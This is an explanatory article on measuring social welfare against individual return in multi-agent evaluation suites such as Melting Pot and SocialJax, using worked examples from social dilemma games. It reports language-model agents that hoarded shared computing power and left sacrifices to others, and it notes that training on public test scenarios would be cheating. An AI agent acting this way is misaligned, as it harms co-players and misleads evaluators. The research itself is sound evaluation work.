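# Measuring social welfare alongside individual return in mixed-motive evaluation suites

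## Individual return, social welfare and why they can diverge

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. In road traffic, for example, all drivers gain when traffic flows, yet each gains a little more by pushing ahead. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) applies this example to self-driving cars, where each car has an incentive to carry its own passenger as quickly as possible, and the competition can cause congestion that slows everyone down.

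AI researchers build small simulated worlds with this structure, place learning programs in them and record what happens. An evaluation suite is a collection of such worlds with fixed rules for testing, such as Melting Pot, which DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) released in 2021. Each test measures how much the tested player earned and how well the group fared, and one can be high when the other is low.

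### Agents, policies and returns

In this field, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is a function that assigns a probability to each available action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After each step the agent may receive a reward, a number the game's designer has attached to some event, such as 1 for picking an apple. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and an agent's individual return is the total reward it collects in an episode.

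The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. The game's state includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the players stand and how many apples hang on the trees. At each step, each of the N players sees part of the state, and all of them choose actions at the same time. The state and the combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each player has its own reward function, but its reward depends on everyone's actions. A policy's return is therefore defined only for a particular set of co-players, and changing them can turn a high return into a low one.

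The collective return is the sum of all players' individual returns. Dividing it by the number of players, N, gives the per-capita return, which *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) uses to measure the performance of a whole group. Both are welfare measures, meaning numbers computed from all players' outcomes to express how well the group fared. Other welfare measures reflect how evenly the returns are distributed or how the worst-off player does, but the sum is enough for the arguments below.

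A player can raise its own return by an act that lowers the sum of all players' returns only in games between two extremes. At one extreme, all players receive the same reward, so whatever helps one helps all. At the other, one player's gain is always another's equal loss, so the sum stays constant.

### The payoff conditions of a social dilemma

Social dilemmas are the mixed-motive games in which this temptation is built into the payoffs. In the simplest version two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four letters label what a player can receive: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

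1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the one who cooperates alone.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting the other player or being the victim.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The first three conditions make cooperation worth having and the fourth makes it hard to keep. "Greed" and "fear" are names for differences between payoffs, so an agent without any feelings can face both. Three classic games differ in which of the two is present:

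| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection pays more whatever the other player does, earning 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure of a cooperative partner earns 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so defection pays only when the partner seems unreliable. Defection should therefore be interpreted differently in the two games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on games of this type, scores welfare separately from skill at finding a Nash equilibrium (an outcome where no player can do better by changing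 only its own choice). In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the equilibrium is not the outcome with the highest welfare, so a model can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

The conditions must hold for each player, but the players' payoffs need not be equal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he defects while his partner cooperates, he serves five years and his partner serves three, so the exploiter looks like the victim if we compare only the raw numbers. Individual returns therefore reliably show who exploited whom only if the players started from comparable positions or the tester has adjusted for the difference.

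### Dilemmas played over time

Cooperation over a shared fishery or road is a long course of conduct rather than a single choice. It comes in degrees, and a player has to learn how to carry it out. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. R is a player's expected long-run return when both players follow cooperative policies, and T is the return of a defecting policy against a cooperative one. S and P are defined similarly. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four returns satisfy the inequalities above.

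In their game Gathering, for example, two players collect apples worth 1 each. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The beam brings no reward, so the only reason to fire it is to have the apples to oneself. Frequent firing therefore counted as defection. Agents trained for 40 million steps under different settings learned aggressive policies where apples grew back slowly or a hit player stayed out for long, and more peaceful ones where apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and averaged the returns to estimate R, P, S and T. Most of the settings that met the dilemma conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

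A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with two curves. In a game with N players, C(m) is a cooperator's return when m of the other players cooperate, and D(m) is a defector's return when m of the others cooperate. The game is a dilemma when C(N−1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and D(m) exceeds C(m) for small m (fear), for large m (greed), or for both. This version has no counterpart to the third two-player condition.

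The same paper calls a dilemma intertemporal if defection is the best policy over a short enough horizon and the damage to the group comes later. Storing food in summer for a hard winter has this form, as do the Melting Pot games Clean Up, about a polluted river, and Commons Harvest, about an orchard that can die. The delay also makes learning harder, because an agent must connect a loss late in the episode with something it did much earlier.

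### Four players and a common pool

A public-goods game makes the divergence easy to compute. Four players hold 10 units each. Each decides how much to put into a common pool, the game multiplies the pool by 1.6, and all four receive equal shares of the result whether they contributed or not. A player who contributes c ends with

10 − c + (1.6 ÷ 4) × (total contributions).

Each unit in the pool returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group. The giver therefore loses and the group gains, as happens with any multiplier between 1 and the number of players. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual laboratory version, which has the same group size and multiplier but gives each player 20 units.

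If every player gives either everything or nothing, five outcomes are possible:

| Contributors | Return of each contributor | Return of each non-contributor | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

A player who switches from contributing to withholding always gains 6. The other three players lose 4 each, or 12 in total, so the group's combined payoff falls by 6.

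Suppose a tester places candidate agents, one at a time, with three players who always contribute, and ranks the candidates by individual return. A candidate that contributes earns 16 and one that withholds earns 22, so the withholder ranks first. Ranking by collective return reverses the order, because the group earns 64 with the contributor and 58 with the withholder. Comparing players within the withholder's trial also favors the withholder, who earns 22 while the others earn 12 each.

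Hughes, Zhu and colleagues define a social dilemma by this reversal, in which players who contribute more earn less than others in their group, but groups that contribute more earn more than other groups. They found both patterns among people playing Clean Up.

Game theorists would call withholding "individually rational" in this game, which here means only that it is best for a player's own payoff given what the others do. The term is a poor predictor of what a given agent will do. In the public-goods game of *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven language models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used a multiplier of 1.6, but with seven agents who could choose to join an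 institution that rewards and punishes its members. Llama-3.3-70B gave almost 19 of its 20 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, gave five or fewer in 69% of cases. These models date from 2024, so the results are only weak evidence about current ones, but the spread between them is reason enough to measure conduct rather than infer it from the payoff table.

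### Free-riding, depletion and exclusion

Agents that pursue their own return can hurt a group in several ways. One is free-riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. A farmer free-rides if he draws water from a village canal but stays at home on the day his neighbours clear it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning. If the others provide the good, I get it anyway, and if they don't, my contribution won't bring it about, so either way I do better by not contributing. The entry also distinguishes free-riding from cases where nobody contributes, which matters for measurement. In those cases the same incentive has harmed the group, but nobody is free-riding because there is no good to benefit from. In the table above, the one player who withholds while three contribute is free-riding. The four players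 who all withhold are not, although their group is by far the poorest.

Resource depletion is harvesting a shared resource faster than it can renew itself. Sea fishing is a familiar example. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports a UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimate that 37.6% of fish stocks are overfished. A player contributes to such a resource by harvesting less, which is harder to see than a payment into a pool.

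Exclusion is keeping other players from a resource by force, territory or selective cooperation. A few regulars who occupy the only tennis court in a public park all afternoon, and let only their friends on, exclude the other visitors. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes an agent that learned to use its beam to keep rivals out of a corner of the map. Exclusion doesn't damage the court, and an orchard may even do better with fewer harvesters, so collective return can be respectable even though the excluded players lose out.

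### Individual return as a proxy objective

A proxy objective is a quantity that developers use to train or score an agent in place of what they, or the people affected, actually want. Individual return is a proxy for the interests of whoever the agent serves, just as a short travel time is a proxy for what a passenger wants from a car. Developers who deploy many such agents also tend to treat it as a sign that the whole system will work, assuming that a group does well if each member does.

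The public-goods game breaks only the second link. The withholder with 22 units has made no mistake and has served its owner as well as the game permits, so better learning would not make it contribute. In the 2017 experiments, Leibo and colleagues gave some agents larger neural networks. These agents defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is hitting a moving rival, and less in Wolfpack, a hunting game where the difficult skill is coordinating with a partner. Greater capability strengthened whichever behaviour was both profitable and hard to learn, and that behaviour was cooperation only in Wolfpack.

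This mismatch is awkward for designers because they care about group goals, such as sustainability or fairness, but must reward individual agents. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) makes this point and warns that even small errors in a handmade reward can lead agents to exploit the proxy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that agents individually aligned with human intentions can still form a misaligned collective, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Those studies do support the weaker claim that safety training and shared goals do not reliably produce good group behaviour.

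### Finding the gap before deployment

A test of one agent alone will usually miss the divergence between individual return and social welfare. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that share an energy reserve. A single withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but similar withdrawals by several agents empty the reserve and reduce later service for all of them. Fixing such problems after they appear may not fully work either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for limited computing power, and some consistently refused to lower their requests and left the sacrifice to others. Rewriting the agents' instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

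Developers also cannot know in advance what mix of other agents their agents will encounter. Leibo and colleagues motivate Melting Pot with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, whose cars may be a small minority on the road or the majority, in a share that may change from day to day.

The scores developers already have from training are a poor substitute for a test. Agents commonly train by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves or with agents that learned beside them. If all players in a symmetric game follow one policy, each can expect the same return, so individual return equals per-capita return and no gap between them can appear. In the public-goods game, four contributors score 16 each and four withholders score 10 each. These scores don't show that a lone contributor among three withholders would earn 4, or that a lone withholder among three contributors would earn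 22 and leave each of the others 4 units worse off.

Agents that learn together also adapt to one another's habits. In a Melting Pot game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well in self-play but badly when a single agent's policy controlled every player, because some had learned specialised jobs and depended on others to do the rest. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 language models and found that scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other than in self-play. Most of that drop came from the most cooperative models, which had looked best in self-play, where no other model could take advantage of them.

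## Choosing a game and checking that it is a dilemma

An evaluator first has to choose a game, and each game can reveal only some of the ways an agent hurts a group. A game where apples always grow back won't reveal the harm done by an agent that strips every orchard bare, and an agent that leaves all maintenance to others looks harmless if nothing needs maintaining. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 substrates, meaning the map, objects and rules of a game without its players. Some substrates are purely competitive or purely cooperative, so an agent cannot raise its own return in them at the expense of social welfare. The five games below cover free-riding, depletion and exclusion.

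### Rules of the spatial games

In Clean Up, seven players share an orchard, and each apple is worth 1 to the player who eats it. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a threshold they stop growing. (The Melting Pot 2.0 text describes growth as "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, which must be a mistake for pollution, and it gives no figures for the pollution or growth rate.) Players can clean only the small stretch of river in front of them, so a cleaner has to walk away from the apples. Each player can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits for 50 steps.

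Apples grow fastest when two players clean the river at the same time, so the group needs only two cleaners at any moment. The difficulty is deciding who they will be. Eating apples does no lasting damage in this game, because growth depends on the river and not on how many apples are left.

Commons Harvest reverses this. There is no river to look after, and eating is what does the damage. An eaten apple, again worth 1, grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples still hang within a distance of 2:

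| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Once a patch loses its last apple, nothing regrows there for the rest of the episode. The patch becomes nearly useless long before that, because apples regrow 25 times more slowly with one apple nearby than with three.

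The game has three forms. In the Open form, anyone can reach any patch, so a patch survives only if all players hold back or someone drives away those who don't. The Closed form adds rooms full of apples, each with a single entrance that one player can defend with the beam. A player who holds a room no longer has to worry about others taking its apples. In the Partnership form, each room has two entrances, so two players must guard it together, and each must trust the other to defend an entrance and harvest with restraint. Locking others out can save the apples in the Closed and Partnership forms. Agapiou and colleagues note that taking turns might in principle yield as much with less inequality, though they had never seen agents learn to do so.

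Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players and 348 berry plants, a third of them red, a third green and a third blue. On each step an unripe berry ripens with probability

p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b,

where b is the number of plants of its colour on the whole map. At the start b is 116 for every colour, so a berry takes about 1,700 steps to ripen on average, and an episode lasts only 2,000. If all 348 plants had one colour, the average wait would fall to about 575 steps. Players can recolour unripe berries with a planting beam, but this takes time they could spend eating. Anyone who plants towards a single colour speeds up the harvest for all 16 players, and an agent that only eats is free-riding on that work.

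The players also differ in their preferred colour, with eight preferring red and eight preferring green by default. A berry is worth 2 to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else. A poor harvest can therefore come from free-riding or from the two groups undoing each other's planting, and a tester needs the record of who planted what to tell these causes apart. An all-blue field would treat both groups equally, but every berry would be worth 1, compared with an average of 1.5 in an all-red field where everyone eats the same number of berries.

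In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, and the walls are the resource. A player claims a wall by painting it. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then yields reward to its owner at a rate of 0.01 per step. Two hits from a beam permanently destroy a wall. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the episode and free all the walls it had claimed.

If everyone stays at home, all nine players earn a steady income. An invader can win a second room, but it has to break through walls that nobody can use afterwards. A player who leaves home leaves its own walls unguarded, which gives others a reason to invade, so one attack can set off many. The collective return falls as more walls are broken, but it may barely change if an invader breaks only a few, removes the owner and repaints the rest, because the invader then earns the income from those walls.

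### An encounter in the Matrix

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix places a payoff table inside a spatial game. Players walk around and collect two kinds of resource, one standing for cooperation and one for defection. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game compares what the two are carrying and pays both. A player's inventory is a list of counts, ρ = (ρ₁, …, ρ_K), for K kinds of resource. The game turns it into a mixed strategy, that is, a set of weights on the available choices:

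v_i = ρ_i ÷ (ρ₁ + … + ρ_K).

The player who fires is the row player and receives v_rowᵀ A v_col, the average of the entries in payoff table A weighted by both players' strategies. In this game the entries are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, in the previous section's notation.

Suppose Ann and Ben meet. Every player starts with one resource of each kind. Ann has picked up three more for cooperation, so her inventory is (4, 1) and her weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Ben has picked up three more for defection, which gives him (1, 4) and weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Four combinations enter the calculation:

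| Combination | Weight | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 | 5 |
| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.84 | 3.84 |

Two players with Ann's inventory would earn 2.76 each, and two with Ben's would earn 1.56 each. The payoffs are in the same order as in the plain table but closer together, so a player can cooperate to different degrees and a tester can measure the degree.

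After an encounter, both players' inventories return to one of each kind. Both players then leave the game for 50 steps in the eight-player version (Arena) or 5 steps in the two-player version (Repeated). Players can see their own inventory but not other players'. In Arena they can choose whom to approach, so they can shun some partners and favour others.

### Matching the game to the failure

| Game | Main failure | How it shows | Also possible |
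|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Free-riding | Eating while others clean | Exclusion from the orchard by beam |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Depletion | Taking the last apples of a patch | Exclusion from a patch by beam |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | Exclusion | One player holds the only entrance | Depletion inside or outside the room |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | Exclusion | Two players hold the two entrances | Depletion by a careless partner |
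| Allelopathic Harvest | Free-riding | Eating while others plant | Conflict over the colour |
| Territory: Rooms | Exclusion | Invading a room or removing its owner | Permanent loss of walls |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Free-riding, between two players | Meeting a cooperator with mostly "defect" resources | Exclusion by choice of partner (Arena) |

The last row stretches the term a little, since two players who meet share no public good. But the defector still benefits from the other player's cooperation and leaves that player worse off.

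A tester should also consider how long an action's consequences take to appear. An agent that never cleans the river may be exploiting others, or may not have learned that cleaning now brings apples later. Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot substrate, mostly avoids this ambiguity because others benefit as soon as a mushroom is eaten. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split equally among all players, so the eater gets 0.4 in a five-player game. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. If an agent still eats only red mushrooms after long training, failure to learn a delayed effect is very unlikely to be the reason.

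### Checking the payoffs

A game's name does not guarantee that it is a dilemma. For Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games, the check is simple arithmetic. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all the conditions of the previous section, including 2R > T + S, since 6 is more than 5. Chicken, however, has R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0. Two cooperators together earn 6, while a cooperator and a defector together earn 7. Chicken therefore fails the condition 2R > T + S, and two players who take turns exploiting each other do better than two who always cooperate. An evaluator who treats every defection in this game as a harm to the group will misjudge good agents.

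Clean Up and Commons Harvest have no payoff table to inspect. Researchers check such games with a Schelling diagram, a plot of the two curves from the previous section, one for a cooperator's return and one for a defector's. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who analysed choices of this kind in 1973. A tester can draw one in five steps:

1. Fix two policies, one that cooperates and one that defects.
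2. Play the game with every mix of the two. With N players, the mixes run from no cooperators to N cooperators. Play each mix several times and rotate who does what.
3. In each mix, average the cooperators' returns and the defectors' returns separately.
4. Plot the averages against x, the number of *other* players who cooperate. In a mix with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has k. The cooperators' average therefore belongs at x = k − 1 and the defectors' average at x = k.
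5. Join the points into a cooperation curve C(x) and a defection curve D(x), and compare them.

The four-player pool from the previous section makes a simple example:

| Other contributors (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), contribute | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| D(x), withhold | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

D lies above C everywhere, so a player gets a higher return by withholding, whatever the others do. The incentive to withhold is fear at the left end, where no one else contributes, and greed at the right end, where everyone else does. But if everyone withholds, each player gets D(0) = 10, less than the C(3) = 16 each would get if everyone contributed. C(3) must also exceed C(0), the return of a lone contributor, and it does.

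The shift in step 4 is easy to miss. In a group with three contributors, the player who withholds earns 22 and the others earn 12, a difference of 10. But a player who switches from contributing to withholding gains only 6, from 16 to 22, because the switch also lowers the number of contributors. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games, defines both curves correctly, but its written conditions require full cooperation to return more than "R_c(0)", the cooperators' return in a group with no cooperators. A tester coding these conditions should instead use R_c(1), the lone cooperator's return.

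### A published example

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schelling diagrams for two new five-player games. OpenCleanup keeps the river and orchard from Cleanup, but players must find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. OpenHarvest keeps the density-dependent regrowth of Commons Harvest and adds apples of different colours and ripeness, whose values players must discover. The hidden rules change between episodes.

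The researchers used one language model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, for all five players and created the two policies with a short instruction. Cooperators were told that they care about the whole group and will give up some of their own apples for it, while defectors were told that they care only about their own score. The rest of the instructions were the same, and no player knew the others' roles. For each number of cooperators from 0 to 5, the researchers ran three episodes of five 400-step trials and averaged the returns.

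In OpenHarvest, defecting gave a higher return than cooperating however many co-players cooperated, so both fear and greed were present, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenCleanup had greed without fear, as in Chicken. A defector among four cooperators earned more than a player in a fully cooperative group, but a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a player in a group of five defectors, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. A player who cleans while nobody else does may therefore be acting purely for its own return.

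These diagrams apply only to the policies used to produce them. The instruction to defectors did not forbid cleaning, so a "defector" in OpenCleanup could still clean when it expected to benefit. Another model, or a policy trained to exploit cooperators, could produce different curves, and with three episodes per mix, some of the differences could be due to chance. The diagrams also depend on the map. Guo and colleagues based most of the SocialJax games on Melting Pot but changed the layouts, so a diagram for one version is only indirect evidence about the other. Repeating the check is practical with their software, which trained agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's standard training code in their comparison.

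The standard conditions also compare only a fully cooperative group with a fully defecting one, so they do not show how the total changes in between. In Clean Up, if four players already clean all the time, the other three serve the group best by eating, as Agapiou and colleagues point out. A fifth cleaner would lower the collective return. A tester should therefore plot a third curve, the collective return against the number of cooperators, because defection harms the group only where this curve is rising. The runs already contain the data for it. In the pool game the curve rises by 6 with each contributor, from 40 to 64. In Melting Pot's Chicken it rises from 0 to 7 and then falls to 6.

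### Players with unequal payoffs or abilities

So far the players have been interchangeable. Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if the conditions hold for each player but at least one of R, P, S and T differs between players. In a sequential dilemma, these are expected returns from a given state of the game, and unequal values in a single state are enough to make it asymmetric. Taken literally, this definition includes almost every spatial game, because a player beside an apple tree expects a higher return than a player at the far end of the map. A tester should worry only about the differences that remain after averaging over starting positions.

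Players can differ in what they earn or in what they can do. Demir and colleagues built examples of both from Commons Harvest and from Coins, a two-player game in which each player has a colour. In ordinary Coins, a player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. In one variant, one player has an ability the other lacks. After it takes a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. In a Harvest variant, half the players have a beam with a wider reach.

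The variant with unequal rewards shows how the symmetric check can mislead. One player earns 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. When the low earner takes the high earner's coin, the high earner loses 3; in the opposite case the low earner loses 1. Suppose 100 coins of each colour appear, and whenever both players want the same coins, each gets half. The returns are then:

| High earner | Low earner | High earner's return | Low earner's return | Collective return |
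|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 225 | −25 | 200 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −75 | 75 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their defections affect the collective return differently. The high earner's defection moves 75 points from the low earner to the high earner and leaves the collective return unchanged, while the low earner's defection reduces it from 200 to 0. A Schelling diagram that averages over both players does not show this difference. Its four values are 100 for mutual cooperation, 150 for exploiting a cooperator, −50 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection, the same as in ordinary Coins under the same assumption.

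The remedy is to draw separate curves for each type of player, as Demir and colleagues do for several Prisoner's Dilemmas with unequal payoffs. They also propose rescaling each player's payoffs by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. For the two prisoners in the previous section, one of whom had a prior conviction, this gives identical tables: 0.67 each for mutual cooperation, 0.33 each for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 when one exploits the other. Rescaled payoffs are suitable for judging who cooperated, but they are a poor basis for adding up welfare because rescaling also makes the two players in the Coins example identical, removing the difference between losing 200 points and losing none.

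### One controller for all players

A game can pass all these checks and still stop being a dilemma because of how the tester connects agents to players. Suppose a developer writes one program that receives the observations of all seven players in Clean Up, chooses all seven actions and aims for the highest collective return. The river still gets dirty, and players still eat nothing while they clean. But shifting the work from one player to another brings no gain in itself, because both players' returns count toward the same total. The program faces a scheduling problem instead, in which it must decide how many players to send to the river, when to relieve them and how to keep the walks short.

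The same happens in Commons Harvest. A single harvester has no reason to take the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the episode. When several players act independently, each has a reason to take it before someone else does. A program that controls all the players is in the same position as the single harvester, because no rival can take what it leaves.

A Schelling diagram won't reveal this problem, because the rules and payoffs haven't changed and separate policies would still produce the same curves. The tester has to check who chooses each player's actions, from what information and for which reward. Using the same model for every player does not by itself amount to shared control. In the main runs of OpenSocialJax, five copies of one language model play together, but each copy sees only its own surroundings and score and cannot send messages, so one copy can still gain at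 the others' expense.

Training can remove the dilemma less visibly. SocialJax includes a version in which all agents receive a common reward. They still act separately, but none can raise its own reward by lowering the group's. A high collective return under a common reward or a single controller is a useful reference point because it indicates how much a well-organised group can earn under the rules. It is no evidence of how the same program would act if it controlled one player and strangers controlled the rest.

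## Placing the tested agents among unfamiliar co-players

A game that passes these checks gives its players a reason to act against the group. Whether an agent does so can depend on who else is playing, so Melting Pot tests trained agents with unfamiliar co-players. The agents under test form the focal population, and the co-players, which come with the suite, form the background population. Leibo and colleagues call a substrate combined with a background population a scenario, and they use scenarios only for testing.

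### From training to test

The protocol has three steps:

1. The developer trains agents on the substrate by any method and for any length of time. Agents may even see their co-players' rewards and observations during training, though a policy that relies on this information will do badly later, when it is missing.
2. Learning stops. Each agent keeps the policy it has, which can still react to events during the episode.
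3. The tester fills some of the players' places with focal agents and the rest with background bots, runs many episodes and records every player's return.

The agents already know the map and the rules when they are tested, so a drop in score between training and test suggests that the new co-players are the cause. In Google DeepMind's code, a scenario's specification needs little more than the name of the substrate, the number of focal players, the number of bots and the set of bots to draw from.

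Agapiou and colleagues regard training on the scenarios as cheating, but the scenarios are public, so only the developer's honesty prevents it. The organisers of a 2023 contest kept 51 new scenarios secret until the final ranking. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, they ran 80 episodes for that ranking, compared with 4 per scenario during development, because scores varied between episodes.

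Researchers also use Melting Pot substrates for other purposes, so a result "on Melting Pot" may not come from this protocol. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and a Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether one policy can play many distinct characters, and its key measures there concern how distinct the behaviour is, not the agents' returns. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) is closer to the protocol because it tests coordination with unfamiliar partners, but it uses only one Melting Pot substrate, alongside two cooking games from elsewhere.

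### The focal per-capita return

Melting Pot's primary score is the focal per-capita return, the mean return of the focal players alone. In slightly simplified notation, Leibo and colleagues define it as

R̄ = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ(π₁, …, π_N)],

where the sum runs over all N players and each policy πᵢ is a random draw from

hᵢ = f^(cᵢ) × g^(1 − cᵢ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of players in the game |
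| cᵢ | 1 if player i is focal, 0 if it belongs to the background |
| m | Number of focal players (the sum of all cᵢ) |
| f | Focal population, as a probability distribution over the trained policies |
| g | Background population, as a probability distribution over the bots' policies |
| πᵢ | Policy that player i follows |
| Rᵢ | Player i's expected return when the players follow these policies |
| E | Average over the random draws of policies |

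The exponents in the second formula set hᵢ to f for a focal player (cᵢ = 1), whose policy comes from the focal population, and to g for a background player (cᵢ = 0). The factor cᵢ in the first formula removes the background players from the sum.

Suppose three focal players in Clean Up earn 24, 30 and 36, and four bots earn 2 each. The score is the focal per-capita return, 90 ÷ 3 = 30. The mean over all seven players is 14, but the score excludes the bots' returns. The bots affect it only by changing how much the focal players earn.

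### Resident, visitor and universalization mode

The balance between focal and background players determines the mode of a test:

| Mode | Players | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Focal players are the minority | How the agents fare under other players' habits |
| Resident | Focal players are the majority | Whether the agents' own habits survive a few strangers |
| Universalization | Every player is a copy of one focal policy | What happens if everyone behaves like this agent |

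Some scenarios fall between the first two rows, with equal numbers of focal and background players.

In Territory: Rooms, for example, agents' returns varied widely with their co-players. Leibo and colleagues trained agents there with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise their own return. These agents earned 236.3 each in self-play and 230.2 in universalization mode. Eight of them earned 186.4 each as residents when one aggressive bot joined them. A lone agent visiting eight aggressive bots earned 27.3, but an agent trained in that scenario earned 273.4, partly because a watchful visitor can claim the walls of bots that have eliminated each other. The A3C agents had learned to live beside peaceful neighbours, and how much they relied on those neighbours became clear only in the visitor scenario.

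Universalization mode has no background population. The tester draws one policy from f and gives it to all N players, whereas in the other modes each focal player gets its own draw. A developer could run the same test during training, and a good result would then not show that the agent copes with anything new. Leibo and colleagues included the mode because it helps diagnose failures.

In 2021 they listed three aims for an agent: doing well across many social situations, dealing with unfamiliar players, and passing this "what if everyone behaved like that?" test. Google DeepMind's project page now lists only the first two, and the Clean Up scenarios in version 2.0 contain no universalization test. A tester can still run one without any bots by loading the same policy for every player.

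### Fixed divisions of labour

Because the tester draws each focal player's policy independently, a population cannot rely on having the right mix of specialists. Imagine seven agents that trained together in Clean Up until two always cleaned and five always ate. Two cleaners are the ideal number, so the group does very well in training, where each agent takes exactly one of the seven places. If a tester instead fills all seven places with independent draws from this population, the number of cleaners varies:

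| Cleaners | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 or more | 32% |

The group has the ideal number of cleaners in only about a third of episodes. In a resident scenario with four focal players and three bots that never clean, the chance of having no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26%. In universalization mode the group always fails, because either all seven players never clean or all seven never eat.

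Trained agents show the same weakness in the chemistry game from the first section. Agents using OPRE, a learning algorithm designed for games with several agents, earned 237.9 each in self-play and 1.5 in universalization mode.

Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed specialisation. An agent can still specialise during an episode by watching the others and taking on whatever job is left, and a population can hold spare specialists of each kind. The penalty makes sense for self-driving cars, since a manufacturer can't choose which of its cars meet at a junction. It makes less sense for a warehouse whose owner always installs two cleaning robots and five carrying robots, because such a team could serve its owner well and still get a low score.

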